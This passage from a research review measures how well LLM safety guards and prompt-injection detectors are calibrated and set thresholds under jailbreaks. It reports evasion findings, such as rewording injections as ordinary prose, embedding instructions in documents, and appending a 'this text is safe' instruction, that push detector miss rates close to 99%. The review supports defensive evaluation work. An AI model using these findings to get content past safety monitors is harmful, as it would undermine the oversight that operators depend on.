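Liu and colleagues also split the responses to jailbreaks by the model that wrote them, keeping the ten models with the most responses. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. WildGuard's was 9.2% on responses from Qwen and 37.3% on those from Koala. If these differences are real, replacing the target model could change the guard's calibration even if the guard itself stays the same.

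The differences are partly noise. Each model contributed between 33 and 69 responses, which Liu and colleagues sorted into 15 bins, so many bins would have held only a few. If a bin holds six responses at a confidence of 0.8, even a perfectly calibrated guard's accuracy in that bin will differ from 0.8 by 13 points on average. The ECE uses the absolute values of these gaps, so they do not cancel, and small samples tend to raise the ECE as well as make it noisier. WildGuard's ECE averaged 19.8% over the ten subsets but was 13.1% on the whole set.

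The paper attributes this to narrow training data. The Llama Guards were trained on responses from Meta's internal Llama models and the Aegis guards on responses from Mistral, while WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers were trained on responses from a wider range of models. The three guards with varied training data had average ECEs between 18.6% and 20.1%, compared with 24.8% to 31.7% for the Llama Guards and Aegis guards, which supports this explanation. However, HarmBench's developers had used the responses in this test to validate one of their classifiers, which may have helped it. Varied training data also did not make the guards more consistent. WildGuard's ECE varied more between models than that of Llama Guard 3, which ranged from 17.1% to 36.5%.

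On responses from GPT-4 and Claude 2, most of the guards had an ECE of 0.0%. Liu and colleagues explain that the attacks mostly failed against these models, which gave clear refusals that any guard could recognise. A low ECE on responses can therefore result from the target model's clear refusals.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A guard's confidence can be calculated from its logits, or the language model can be asked to state how sure it is. Hu compared the two methods on the seven benchmarks that make up Safety-Flag. Six general-purpose language models chose whether (A) to flag the text or (B) not to, and gave a confidence from 1 to 10. Hu calculated the token-probability confidence from the logits of the two option letters, and used ten bins for ECE.

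Hu rescaled the token probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the gap between the two logits by a number called the temperature. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, over 20 random splits. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. A temperature of 9.0 turns a score of 0.953 into 0.58, so Llama's raw probabilities were far too extreme.

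The last two columns of the table show how well each kind of confidence identifies mistakes. They give the average error rate that remains as human reviewers take over more and more of the texts, starting with the least confident verdicts, so lower values are better.

| Model | ECE, token probability | The same after scaling | ECE, stated confidence | Remaining error, token probability | Remaining error, stated confidence |
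|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.6% | 3.8% | 8.8% | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7% | 4.8% | 4.0% | 24.6% | 30.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8% | 3.7% | 10.5% | 8.2% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 5.1% | 8.6% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.7% | 3.5% | 16.6% | 13.7% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 11.8% | 18.9% | 30.0% | 32.9% |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than raw token probabilities for all six models, but worse at identifying mistakes. After scaling, the token probabilities had the lower ECE for every model except OLMo. Scaled token probabilities are therefore probably the better choice for an operator who has access to the logits and some labelled texts. Stated confidence is useful mainly when a provider does not reveal the logits, as with gpt-5.4-mini, which Hu tested for reference.

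The wording of the question also affects which errors a model makes. Hu swapped the letters of the two options for four of the models on three benchmarks. In four of the twelve cases, all with Gemma or OLMo, the model switched between mostly flagging too much and mostly flagging too little.

Safety-Flag also includes four dedicated guards. Their average ECEs over six of the benchmarks were 7.6% for Aegis, 9.2% for WildGuard, 15.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8% for ShieldGemma, all below the 20.5% average of the general-purpose models. Aegis and WildGuard had an advantage because each was trained on data that overlapped with one of the benchmarks. Hu did not try temperature scaling on the guards.

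Only one of the seven benchmarks, drawn from WildGuard's data, includes jailbreak-style prompts. Four of the six general-purpose models had a lower ECE on it than their average across all seven. This is weak evidence that jailbreaks do not always harm calibration, because the benchmark has only 200 prompts, not all of them are adversarial, and half are harmless. Hu does not report the guards' ECE for each benchmark.

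### Newer guards

There are few calibration results for newer guards under jailbreaks. The 2026 studies described here test newer guards on ordinary text, on other kinds of unfamiliar input, or on jailbreaks without measuring calibration. The main evidence on calibration under jailbreaks is still Liu and colleagues' figures, which cover guards from 2023 and 2024.

On ordinary text, newer guards are not clearly better calibrated than older ones. Lek and colleagues report average ECEs of 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 10.9% for WildGuard. How a guard produces its label may matter more than its age. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for images and text. The one that outputs only a label had an ECE of 4.3%. The other writes out its reasoning first, and 99.8% of its scores were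 at zero or one, so they don't distinguish doubtful cases from clear ones.

Other kinds of unfamiliar input can also make calibration much worse. *UniGuard* (2026) tests guards on records of AI agents' actions and on safety policies absent from training. Its own guard's average ECE was 35.4 points lower than the smallest Qwen3Guard's, which must therefore have been at least 35.4%. Lek and colleagues measured 16.6% for the same Qwen3Guard model on ordinary benchmarks.

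In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether guards can judge a response from its first ten tokens. They had the target model complete each opening 16 times and compared the guard's score with the share of completions that were unsafe. Averaged over three target models and three datasets, the ECE was 19% for Qwen3Guard, 23% for gpt-oss-safeguard and 61% for PolyGuard. This test is hard for guards that were not trained to forecast. Huang and colleagues also ran six jailbreak attacks, but for those they report only attack success rates.

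Another approach is to train a separate model to estimate whether a guard's verdict is right. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (*CorrectGuard*, 2026) did this for three newer guards on 13 datasets, including one of jailbreaks, and tested each estimator on a dataset it had not seen. The estimates could still help sort right verdicts from wrong ones, even where their calibration got worse. Faulkner and colleagues treated the guards as black boxes, so their results do not show how well calibrated the guards' own scores were.

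Biswas comes closest to a new measurement on jailbreaks. One of the test sets for the three prompt-injection detectors contains 396 role-play and other jailbreak prompts and 398 harmless ones. The share of attacks the detectors missed ranged from 1% to 97% depending on the kind of attack, but the average probability of "safe" they gave the missed attacks (the severity) was always between 0.99 and 1.00. However, these detectors are small classifiers built to find injected instructions, and the larger guard models that screen for harmful content may behave differently.

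## Does a threshold set on ordinary traffic still work?

A threshold set on harmless traffic keeps its false positive rate only while the harmless traffic stays the same. In tests on new prompts, thresholds meant to block 5% of harmless texts have blocked anywhere from under 2% to almost 80%. An operator can restore the intended rate by resetting the threshold on the new harmless traffic. This doesn't control the share of attacks caught, because the threshold is set without using any attacks.

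### Setting the threshold from harmless scores

An operator with a 1% target and a sample of 1,000 harmless messages puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score. In the notation of Tehabsim and colleagues, the threshold is

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\bigl(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\bigr)$$

where *C* is the sample of harmless texts, *s*(*x*) is the score of text *x*, and α is the false positive rate the operator will accept. *Q* is the quantile, so an α of 1% gives the 99th percentile of the harmless scores.

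The 1% assumes that the next harmless message comes from the same traffic as the 1,000 in the sample, so that every ordering of the 1,001 scores is equally likely (a property called exchangeability). Ignoring ties, the new message is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks. It reaches the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,001, or almost exactly 1%.

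This argument holds even if the guard can't detect attacks. A guard that scored every text at random would also block 1% of harmless messages, but it would catch only 1% of attacks. A much better guard with the same false positive rate might catch 95%.

The 1% is also an average over possible samples, and with a small sample the threshold depends on a few unusually high scores. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, measured this for linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They split 250 harmless prompts in half 100 times, each time setting a threshold on one half and testing it on the other. With a 5% target, the threshold typically flagged 5.0% of the test prompts, but in about one split in twenty it flagged 10% or more. With a 1% target, it flagged 4.5% or more in about one split in twenty.

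### Three detectors with frozen thresholds

Biswas tested how well three detectors catch attacks when an operator sets each threshold once and never changes it. The detectors were ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million-parameter and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the detector's scores on 399 harmless standalone prompts. The thresholds were 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 and 0.021 for the smaller one.

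The thresholds then stayed the same across five test sets. The first set contains the same 399 harmless prompts, so only the other four involve a shift in the harmless texts. Each table cell gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of harmless texts blocked.

| Test set | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections as standalone prompts | 54.8% / 1.0% | 53.2% / 1.0% | 83.7% / 1.0% |
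| Jailbreaks | 13.6% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 16.6% | 8.3% / 19.6% |
| Scams and misinformation injected into documents | 65.0% / 39.7% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 90.0% / 2.7% |
| Instructions in documents that change the model's task | 69.3% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 96.7% / 2.7% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | no attacks / 46.0% | no attacks / 19.2% | no attacks / 13.0% |

On the first set, every detector blocked 1% of harmless prompts, as intended, and missed more than half of the attacks. The harmless traffic had not changed, so an outdated threshold did not cause these misses.

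The detectors did best on the jailbreaks. Biswas's explanation is that these prompts, such as role-play, resemble what the detectors were built to catch, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The two Prompt-Guard detectors also blocked 17% and 20% of the harmless prompts in that set. With thresholds that lowered those rates to 1%, they would probably have missed more attacks. ProtectAI-v2's false-positive rate stayed close to its target, so its 13.6% miss rate is the fairest of the three. The other attacks in the panel are prompt injections, so their miss rates don't measure how often the detectors miss jailbreaks.

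The severity of 0.99 to 1.00 reported earlier is partly a result of thresholds this low, but the missed attacks also scored well below the thresholds. The jailbreaks that ProtectAI-v2 missed had an average score of 0.005, against a threshold of 0.028. For the smaller Prompt-Guard-2, the average was 0.010, against a threshold of 0.021. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed only four jailbreaks, too few for an estimate.

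The calibration figures vary just as much by type of attack. The larger Prompt-Guard-2's pooled ECE of 0.062 and attack-only ECE of 0.907, mentioned earlier, are for scams and misinformation injected into documents. On jailbreaks, its attack-only ECE was 0.059, compared with 0.169 for ProtectAI-v2 and 0.364 for the smaller Prompt-Guard-2.

The larger Prompt-Guard-2 caught 78% of those scams and misinformation despite its bad calibration. Its attack-only ECE of 0.907 means that the attacks scored 0.093 on average, which is low but far above the threshold of 0.004. With that average, no more than 18.6% of the attacks can score 0.5 or higher, so at a threshold of 0.5 the detector would have missed at least 81% of them. Setting the threshold from the scores of harmless inputs made up for much of the bad calibration, but the detector then blocked 14.5% of the harmless documents.

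### When harmless texts or the model change

Alpman and Altun chose a threshold that gave a 5% false positive rate on harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset, then applied it to XSTest. The false positive rate rose to 27.4% for probes trained on the model they monitored, and to 30.9% for probes trained on one model and transferred to another. XSTest's harmless prompts are worded to resemble dangerous ones, so ordinary users would probably trigger fewer false positives.

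Real users' prompts are a better guide, and thresholds can miss their targets on those too. MTK, the detector described earlier that flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of them at a 5% target, compares a prompt's internal representations with those of stored harmless and malicious examples. Tehabsim and colleagues had set its threshold on only 200 curated instructions, but sample size was not the main problem, since thresholds set on equally small samples of real users' prompts gave lower false positive rates. Detectors can also flag fewer prompts than intended. HiddenDetect flagged only 1.6% to 2.6% of real users' prompts when it monitored Mistral.

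Even a change in formatting can cause false positives. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, a fine-tuned detector blocked 91.8% of harmless texts after a prefix that looked like an instruction was added to them. Changing the subject matter led to different errors in different detectors. One missed many more attacks in texts about code, while its false positive rate stayed low. Another still caught attacks in code but blocked more harmless legal texts. A single F1 score for the new subjects would not show which kind of error had increased.

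Thresholds for classifiers of images and text can also fail on new data. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two vision-language models, set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on one safety benchmark, and applied them to another. Thresholds set on VSCBench gave false positive rates of 1.7% to 13.6% on MSSBench, but thresholds set on MSSBench gave rates of 55.0% to 79.5% on VSCBench. A threshold that transfers well in one direction may therefore fail in the other.

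A threshold set on one dataset can produce many more false positives on another, even after the model's probabilities are calibrated. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, asked seven vision-language models directly whether an input was safe. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on one benchmark's training data. The rate averaged 5.4% to 6.0% on that benchmark's test data and 16.2% to 17.4% on a second benchmark. After calibration on the first benchmark, the rates on the second were 17.4% and 19.5%.

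Most calibration methods apply an increasing function to the scores. A threshold set at a quantile moves with the scores, so the guard blocks the same texts as it did before calibration. When Weng and colleagues averaged the score over 15 wordings of the question, the false positive rate was 17.4% both with and without calibration. The 19.5% came from a single wording, which they had chosen together with its calibration function.

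A threshold can also become outdated when the language model changes, even if the prompts stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe and its 1% threshold fixed while replacing the language model that the probe reads. Across 18 cases drawn from 16 updates of public models, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one.

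Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version caused the largest rise in the false positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, but the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The false positive rate fell in only one case, an update from one instruction-tuned Mistral to the next, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC again hardly changed, from 0.978 to 0.973, so an operator who checked only the AUROC after an update would have missed both problems.

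### What a reset restores

Resetting the threshold on current harmless texts brings the false positive rate back near its target. In Alpman and Altun's tests, the rate on XSTest returned to about 5%, and in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, MTK's rate on new prompts from real users was between 3.2% and 5.4%. Shire and Kim rescored harmless prompts they had kept from before the update, and in the first half of their cases they got within 4% of their target on average (a ratio of 0.96 to 1.02). Zhang and colleagues report 4.2% to 5.1%, but they measured the rate on the same texts they used to set the threshold, so a result near 5% was guaranteed.

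The rank argument predicts these successes even for a useless guard, so they are little evidence of how well a guard detects harmful prompts. In Alpman and Altun's comparison, at a false positive rate of about 5% on XSTest, the best probes caught 86.0% of the harmful prompts, while a different method of transferring probes between models caught 6.2% at the same rate.

What a reset does for detection depends on which scores have moved:

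- If harmless texts and attacks have all moved up by the same amount, the new threshold moves up with them and restores both error rates.
- If only the harmless texts have moved up, the new threshold is higher and the guard catches fewer attacks than before the reset.
- If only the attacks have moved down, the harmless scores are unchanged, so the new threshold is the same as the old one. The reset does nothing.

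An attacker who rewords a harmful request creates the last of these situations. An operator who reset the threshold every day would then get the same value each time.

MTK shows how a threshold can fail when harmless prompts score higher than those used to set it. With Llama-2 as the monitored model, a threshold set on curated instructions caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve families, but it also flagged 23.6% of real users' prompts in one dataset. Raising the threshold to suit real users reduced the false positive rate to 5.4%, but average detection fell to 57.0%.

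Biswas found a more extreme case with injected documents. ProtectAI-v2 scored some harmless documents so high that a false positive rate of 1% required a threshold of almost 1. At that threshold, it missed 98% of the scams and misinformation and 99% of the task-changing instructions. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 needed a threshold of 0.013 instead of 0.004, which raised its miss rate on scams and misinformation from 21.7% to 68.3% because nearly half of those 60 attacks scored between the two thresholds. On jailbreaks, where ProtectAI-v2's false positive rate had barely changed, resetting the threshold only raised its miss rate from 13.6% to 14.1%.

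Zhang and colleagues distinguish threshold shift, which a new threshold can repair, from ranking collapse, in which the guard no longer scores harmful texts above harmless ones. Their transferred probes had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. With a reset threshold, they caught 6.4% to 14.4% of harmful inputs on average, compared with 34.4% to 88.9% for probes trained on the new benchmark. Even a threshold chosen using the test labels raised detection to only 14.8% at best, so the transferred probes needed new training data.

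However, a high AUROC does not prove that resetting the threshold will work. Biswas's language-model judge, which ranked task-changing instructions well but missed 80.5% of them, blocked only 0.1% of harmless documents. Biswas concludes that only the threshold was wrong. That may be true, since a target of blocking 1% of harmless documents would have allowed a lower threshold, but Biswas does not report the judge's miss rate after a reset. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, some detectors with AUROCs above 0.9 still missed most attacks of a given family after a reset. At a 1% target, none of the detectors that read the model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

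### Why lowering the threshold recovers few near-zero attacks

An operator might accept more false positives and lower the threshold to catch more attacks, but this adds only the attacks that score between the old threshold and the new one. The guard in the earlier example gives a score of 0.03 to its 60 missed attacks and to all 9,900 harmless prompts. Lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.04 catches no more attacks, and lowering it to 0.03 blocks every prompt.

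ProtectAI-v2 comes fairly close to this on standalone injections. Its attack-only ECE there was 0.588, so the attacks scored 0.412 on average. The 55% it missed at a threshold of 0.028 had an average score of about 0.001, so the 45% it caught must have averaged about 0.91. At most 18% of the caught attacks can therefore have scored below 0.5, which means that lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.028 caught at most another 8% of all the attacks. To catch most of the rest, the operator would have to lower the threshold again by a factor of ten or more, into the range where harmless prompts are likely to score as well.

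In other cases, lowering the threshold slightly catches many more attacks. SAA, one of the twelve attack families in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, puts the request into a template and adds an optimised suffix. With Llama-2 as the monitored model, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The attack scores were bunched just below the higher threshold. With Llama-3, MTK caught 0.2% of SAA attacks after the threshold was reset.

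## Why are guards confident when they are wrong?

A guard makes a confident mistake when it picks the wrong label and gives that label a probability near 1. Experiments explain much of why guards pick the wrong label. Guards react to surface wording, and several judge a response partly by the prompt that came before it. Their high confidence probably comes from training on labels that allow only "safe" or "unsafe". That explanation follows from the mathematics of training, but no controlled experiment has tested it on guards under jailbreaks.

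### Wording and placement

The three detectors Biswas tested missed most of the task-changing instructions hidden in documents. To find out why, Biswas varied the wording and placement of the instructions separately. Each instruction was either openly harmful or a harmless-sounding order that changes the model's task, and it appeared either alone as a prompt or inside one of a fixed set of documents. A detector that reacts to harmful wording should score harmful instructions higher than harmless-sounding ones in both places, while one that recognises injections should score instructions higher when they are inside a document. The table gives the average scores.

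| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

All three detectors scored a harmless-sounding instruction inside a document at 0.07 or less, even though it is a real attack. Moving an instruction into a document lowered five of the six average scores and raised the sixth only from 0.001 to 0.005, so the detectors do not recognise an injection by its placement.

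Biswas concludes that the detectors react to harmful content instead. That fits the larger Prompt-Guard-2, which scored harmful wording higher in both places, but not ProtectAI-v2, which scored harmless-sounding instructions more than twice as high as harmful ones when they stood alone. For ProtectAI-v2, the surrounding text seems to matter more. When Biswas surrounded the same harmless-sounding instructions with 600 characters of text, the average score was 0.007 in a coherent document and 0.600 in meaningless padding, so the document's content, rather than its length, lowered the score.

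In another test, Biswas added a short instruction to about 210 attacks, telling the classifier that the text was safe. The average attack score rose from 0.176 to 0.666 for ProtectAI-v2 and from 0.029 to 0.353 for the larger Prompt-Guard-2, presumably because the added instruction used the commanding language of an injection. The average score from a language model acting as a judge fell from 0.049 to 0.017, and the judge missed 31 attacks that it had caught before.

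Biswas also had a language model rewrite 91 injections as ordinary prose, then kept whichever version each detector scored lowest. The miss rate of the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model rose from 59.3% to 98.9%. This is weaker evidence about the effect of wording, because the rewriting also reduced the share of injections that worked on a target model, from 38.5% to 15.4%. Biswas calls the wording-and-placement experiment exploratory because the idea for it came after the main results.

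### Where the shortcuts come from

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, measured how often detectors flagged 113 harmless prompts before and after removing words that are common in attacks. ProtectAI-v2's false positive rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, and Prompt-Guard-2's fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. The rate for deepset's detector barely changed, from 87.6% to 86.7%, so something other than those words triggered it.

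These prompts were all harmless, so the test shows that suspicious words raise scores, but not that leaving them out helps attacks go undetected. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that attacks without the learned cues got past defences 73% to 86% of the time. However, these defences were AI agents trained to resist injections, not separate guards.

A classifier learns whatever separates the two classes in its training data, which may have little to do with harm. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) gives a clear example from probes that read an agent's internal activations. In the standard training data, injections arrive at predictable points in a conversation and make the text longer. A simple classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven numbers about position and length, without access to the text or the model.

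Kale and Vishwanath then added harmless examples to the training data that matched the attacks in position or formatting. With the classifier itself unchanged, the median share of attack-free conversations it flagged fell from 59% to 17%, and the share of harmless texts formatted like attacks fell from 95% to 11%. The shortcuts therefore came from the training data. Removing them also made the classifier miss more plainly worded attacks in applications that were absent from training, where the share it flagged at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 89% to 58%.

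Lek and colleagues found that guards that screen for harmful content react similarly to fragments of text. They revealed each XSTest prompt a tenth at a time and rescored it at each step. Several guards jumped from a low score to near-certain "unsafe" when a suspicious phrase appeared, even in harmless prompts. In one example, moving the words "credit card details" within the sentence could reverse the verdict.

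### A lean towards one label

Liu and colleagues tested whether guards favour a label before reading anything meaningful. They gave six guards a prompt containing only a space, then one containing only the word "unsafe". The last column below shows the difference between the two scores as a change in the gap between the logits.

| Guard | "Safe" for a space | "Safe" for the word "unsafe" | Change in logit gap |
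|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% | 2.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% | 2.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% | 2.1 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 29.4% | 9.5% | 1.4 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 53.1% | 16.5% | 1.7 |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% | 2.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that one word can make many guards confidently predict "unsafe". It did so for Llama Guard and the two Aegis guards, but the other three still favoured "safe". The word moved the logit gap about as much in WildGuard as in Llama Guard, but of these two, only Llama Guard changed its verdict, because it had started much closer to the decision boundary.

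The guards clearly score a blank message differently, but that may not be a fault. A blank message is harmless, so 99.5% "safe" is a reasonable answer. Across all six guards, the lean towards "safe" on a blank message had almost no relation to ECE on jailbreak prompts. WildGuard leaned furthest towards "safe" and had the lowest ECE, while Llama Guard leaned less and had the highest. A built-in lean may contribute to confident misses, but this test doesn't show that it does.

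### Judging the response by the prompt

A response classifier should decide whether the response is harmful, using the prompt only to interpret it. Liu and colleagues checked this by replacing the responses to 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts with a single space. A blank response can't be harmful, but the average probability of "safe" depended heavily on the prompt:

| Guard | After safe prompts | After unsafe prompts |
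|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9% | 16.4% |

In a more realistic test than the one with blank responses, Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompts, the average "unsafe" score rose by 0.386 for Qwen3Guard, 0.292 for WildGuard and 0.206 for Llama Guard 3. The share of responses that Qwen3Guard flagged rose by 42 percentage points. Average scores from ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and responses, changed by less than 0.02.

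The prompt is a poor guide to whether a response is harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven models and found that at least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were safe. A guard that relies on the prompt will therefore tend to flag refusals and other harmless answers.

Both experiments used harmless responses, so they demonstrate false positives. The reverse effect, in which a disguised prompt makes a harmful response look safer, is a conjecture. If this effect were strong, disguising the requests should have made response calibration much worse, but calibration barely changed on average. Llama Guard 3's calibration improved, perhaps because hiding the plainly harmful requests removed some of its many false positives.

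### Length

Many jailbreaks are much longer than ordinary prompts, so guards might fail on them simply because of their length. Liu and colleagues split the jailbreaks into three groups by length and calculated the ECE for each:

| Guard | Under 200 | 200 to 499 | 500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.4% | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 60.9% | 61.9% | 50.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 49.6% | 46.7% | 33.4% |

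They describe the results as similar across the groups and conclude that the guards are vulnerable to the jailbreaks themselves, not to their length. "Similar" is too strong, since Llama Guard 3's ECE was 16 points lower on the longest jailbreaks than on the shortest, and Llama Guard 2's was 10 points lower. But the conclusion that long prompts aren't the problem still holds. The short jailbreaks harmed calibration at least as much as the longer ones for two of the guards, and slightly more than the longest ones for the third.

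The comparison can't isolate the effect of length, because different attacks produce prompts of different lengths. The longest group may simply contain more attacks that Llama Guard 3 detects. A better test would add harmless filler to the same jailbreaks. Lek and colleagues did something similar with harmful prompts, adding filler and varying the position of the decisive phrase. Several guards performed much worse when the phrase came early in a long prompt, so length can matter in combination with position.

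### Why scores end up near 0 or 1

None of this explains why a wrong score would also be extreme. A guard that reacts to a suspicious word could still give a score of 0.6. In Lek and colleagues' tests, for example, IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 12 of 113 harmless prompts that each contained three such words, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 71%.

The usual explanation for extreme scores starts with the training labels. Developers label each text as simply safe or unsafe, which amounts to a target probability of 0 or 1 (a hard label). Training then adjusts the model to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. For an unsafe text, with *g* for the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits, the loss and its slope are

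$$L = -\log p_{\text{unsafe}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-g}\right), \qquad \frac{dL}{dg} = -(1 - p_{\text{unsafe}})$$

The slope is negative for every finite gap, so widening the gap always reduces the loss. Widening it from 3 to 6 raises the score from 0.953 to 0.998 and reduces the loss from 0.049 to 0.002. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) notes that training still favors a wider gap even after a model classifies every training example correctly. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) points out that the loss would reach its minimum only with infinitely large weights.

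A guard trained on hard labels need not be overconfident. If it could not tell 100 training texts apart, and 90 of them were labelled "unsafe", it would minimize its average loss by scoring them all at 0.9, which is perfectly calibrated. But a large network can usually tell its training texts apart and learn each label separately, so it can push every score towards 0 or 1. Guo and colleagues observed that as image classifiers continued training, their probabilities became more extreme and this loss eventually got worse on new data.

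Overconfidence has causes other than model size. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that logistic regression, a far simpler model, is overconfident even when its form exactly matches the process that generated the data. The excess confidence is roughly proportional to the ratio of input features to training examples.

The loss also depends only on the training texts, so it doesn't reward a moderate score on an unfamiliar text. Suppose a guard computes its logit gap as a weighted sum of features of the text. It gives a typical unsafe training text a gap of 2, for a score of 0.88, and an unfamiliar jailbreak a gap of −1, for a score of 0.27. If further training triples all the weights, the gaps become 6 and −3. The training text's score rises to 0.998, which lowers its loss, but the jailbreak's score falls to 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard misses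 the jailbreak both before and after the further training, but is confident only after it. This example is simplified, since real training doesn't scale every weight equally.

Training on hard labels doesn't explain every guard's behavior. WildGuard seems to have been mostly underconfident on jailbreaks, and the Aegis guards were less prone to extreme scores than the Llama Guards. Models can also give extreme scores without training on safety labels. The general-purpose models in Hu's tests weren't trained as guards, yet their raw probabilities were far too extreme. Hard labels could still contribute, though, because language models are also trained to predict each next token from a single correct answer.

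One way to test the explanation is to train on soft labels, which are target probabilities between 0 and 1. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes getting them by moving every hard label slightly towards the middle (label smoothing) or by using the disagreement among several human annotators. With a target of 0.95, the loss is lowest at a logit gap of 2.9, and widening the gap further increases the loss. Soft labels therefore limit scores on the training texts, but they set no target for unfamiliar ones.

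Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard on soft labels, each giving the estimated probability that a partly written response would become unsafe. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 71.9% lower than that of the best competing guard. However, ProbGuard also uses the target model's output probabilities, and it was trained for the forecasting task used in the test, so the soft labels may explain only part of the improvement.

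Lek and colleagues kept hard labels for LLaDA-Guard but changed what the model learns. The guard compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text, which should leave less room for shortcuts. Its average ECE on ordinary benchmarks was 8.75%, the lowest of the 13 guards they tested, though Llama Guard 3 was close behind. The reason for the better calibration is uncertain. When they used the same model to predict the label directly, its F1 fell, but they did not report its ECE. Isolating the role of hard labels would require training the same guard with and without them, keeping everything else equal, and comparing the two versions' scores on jailbreaks.

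## Does any guardrail resist every attack family?

No guardrail in the published comparisons resists every family of attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, the guardrail that did best against one multi-turn attack still let 71% of attempts through. A 2026 study tested a guard that stopped 11 of 13 attacks almost completely, but for the other two it blocked fewer than half of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. These results cover only the guardrails and attacks tested, so they do not prove that a guardrail resistant to every family is impossible.

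### Thirteen guardrail configurations and nine attacks

Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail configurations with nine attacks from the five families described earlier. The target models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Vicuna.

A guardrail could be almost perfect against one family and useless against another. With Llama-3-8B as the target, Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard let through none of the manual role-play jailbreaks and all of the Bengali prompts. GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, was more even on these two when it checked prompts, letting through 0.9% of the manual jailbreaks and 34.9% of the Bengali prompts. But it let through 96.0% of the multi-turn X-Teaming attacks.

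GradientCuff had the lowest pass rate on X-Teaming, 71.0%. It examines how the target model's tendency to refuse changes when the prompt changes slightly, so its results depend on the target model. With Vicuna instead of Llama-3-8B, its pass rate was 96.0%. An operator who changes the target model may therefore lose much of the protection from this kind of guardrail.

Most of the attacks had 100 prompts each, so chance alone can shift a pass rate by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Small differences between guardrails are therefore unreliable, but chance cannot explain the gap between 0.9% and 96.0%.

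The finding about attack families comes from Wang and colleagues' attack-by-attack results, in which every configuration let through most instances of at least one attack. They conclude instead that no guardrail excels at security, cost and usability all at once, a standard that a guardrail could miss just by being slow.

### Two guards against thirteen attacks

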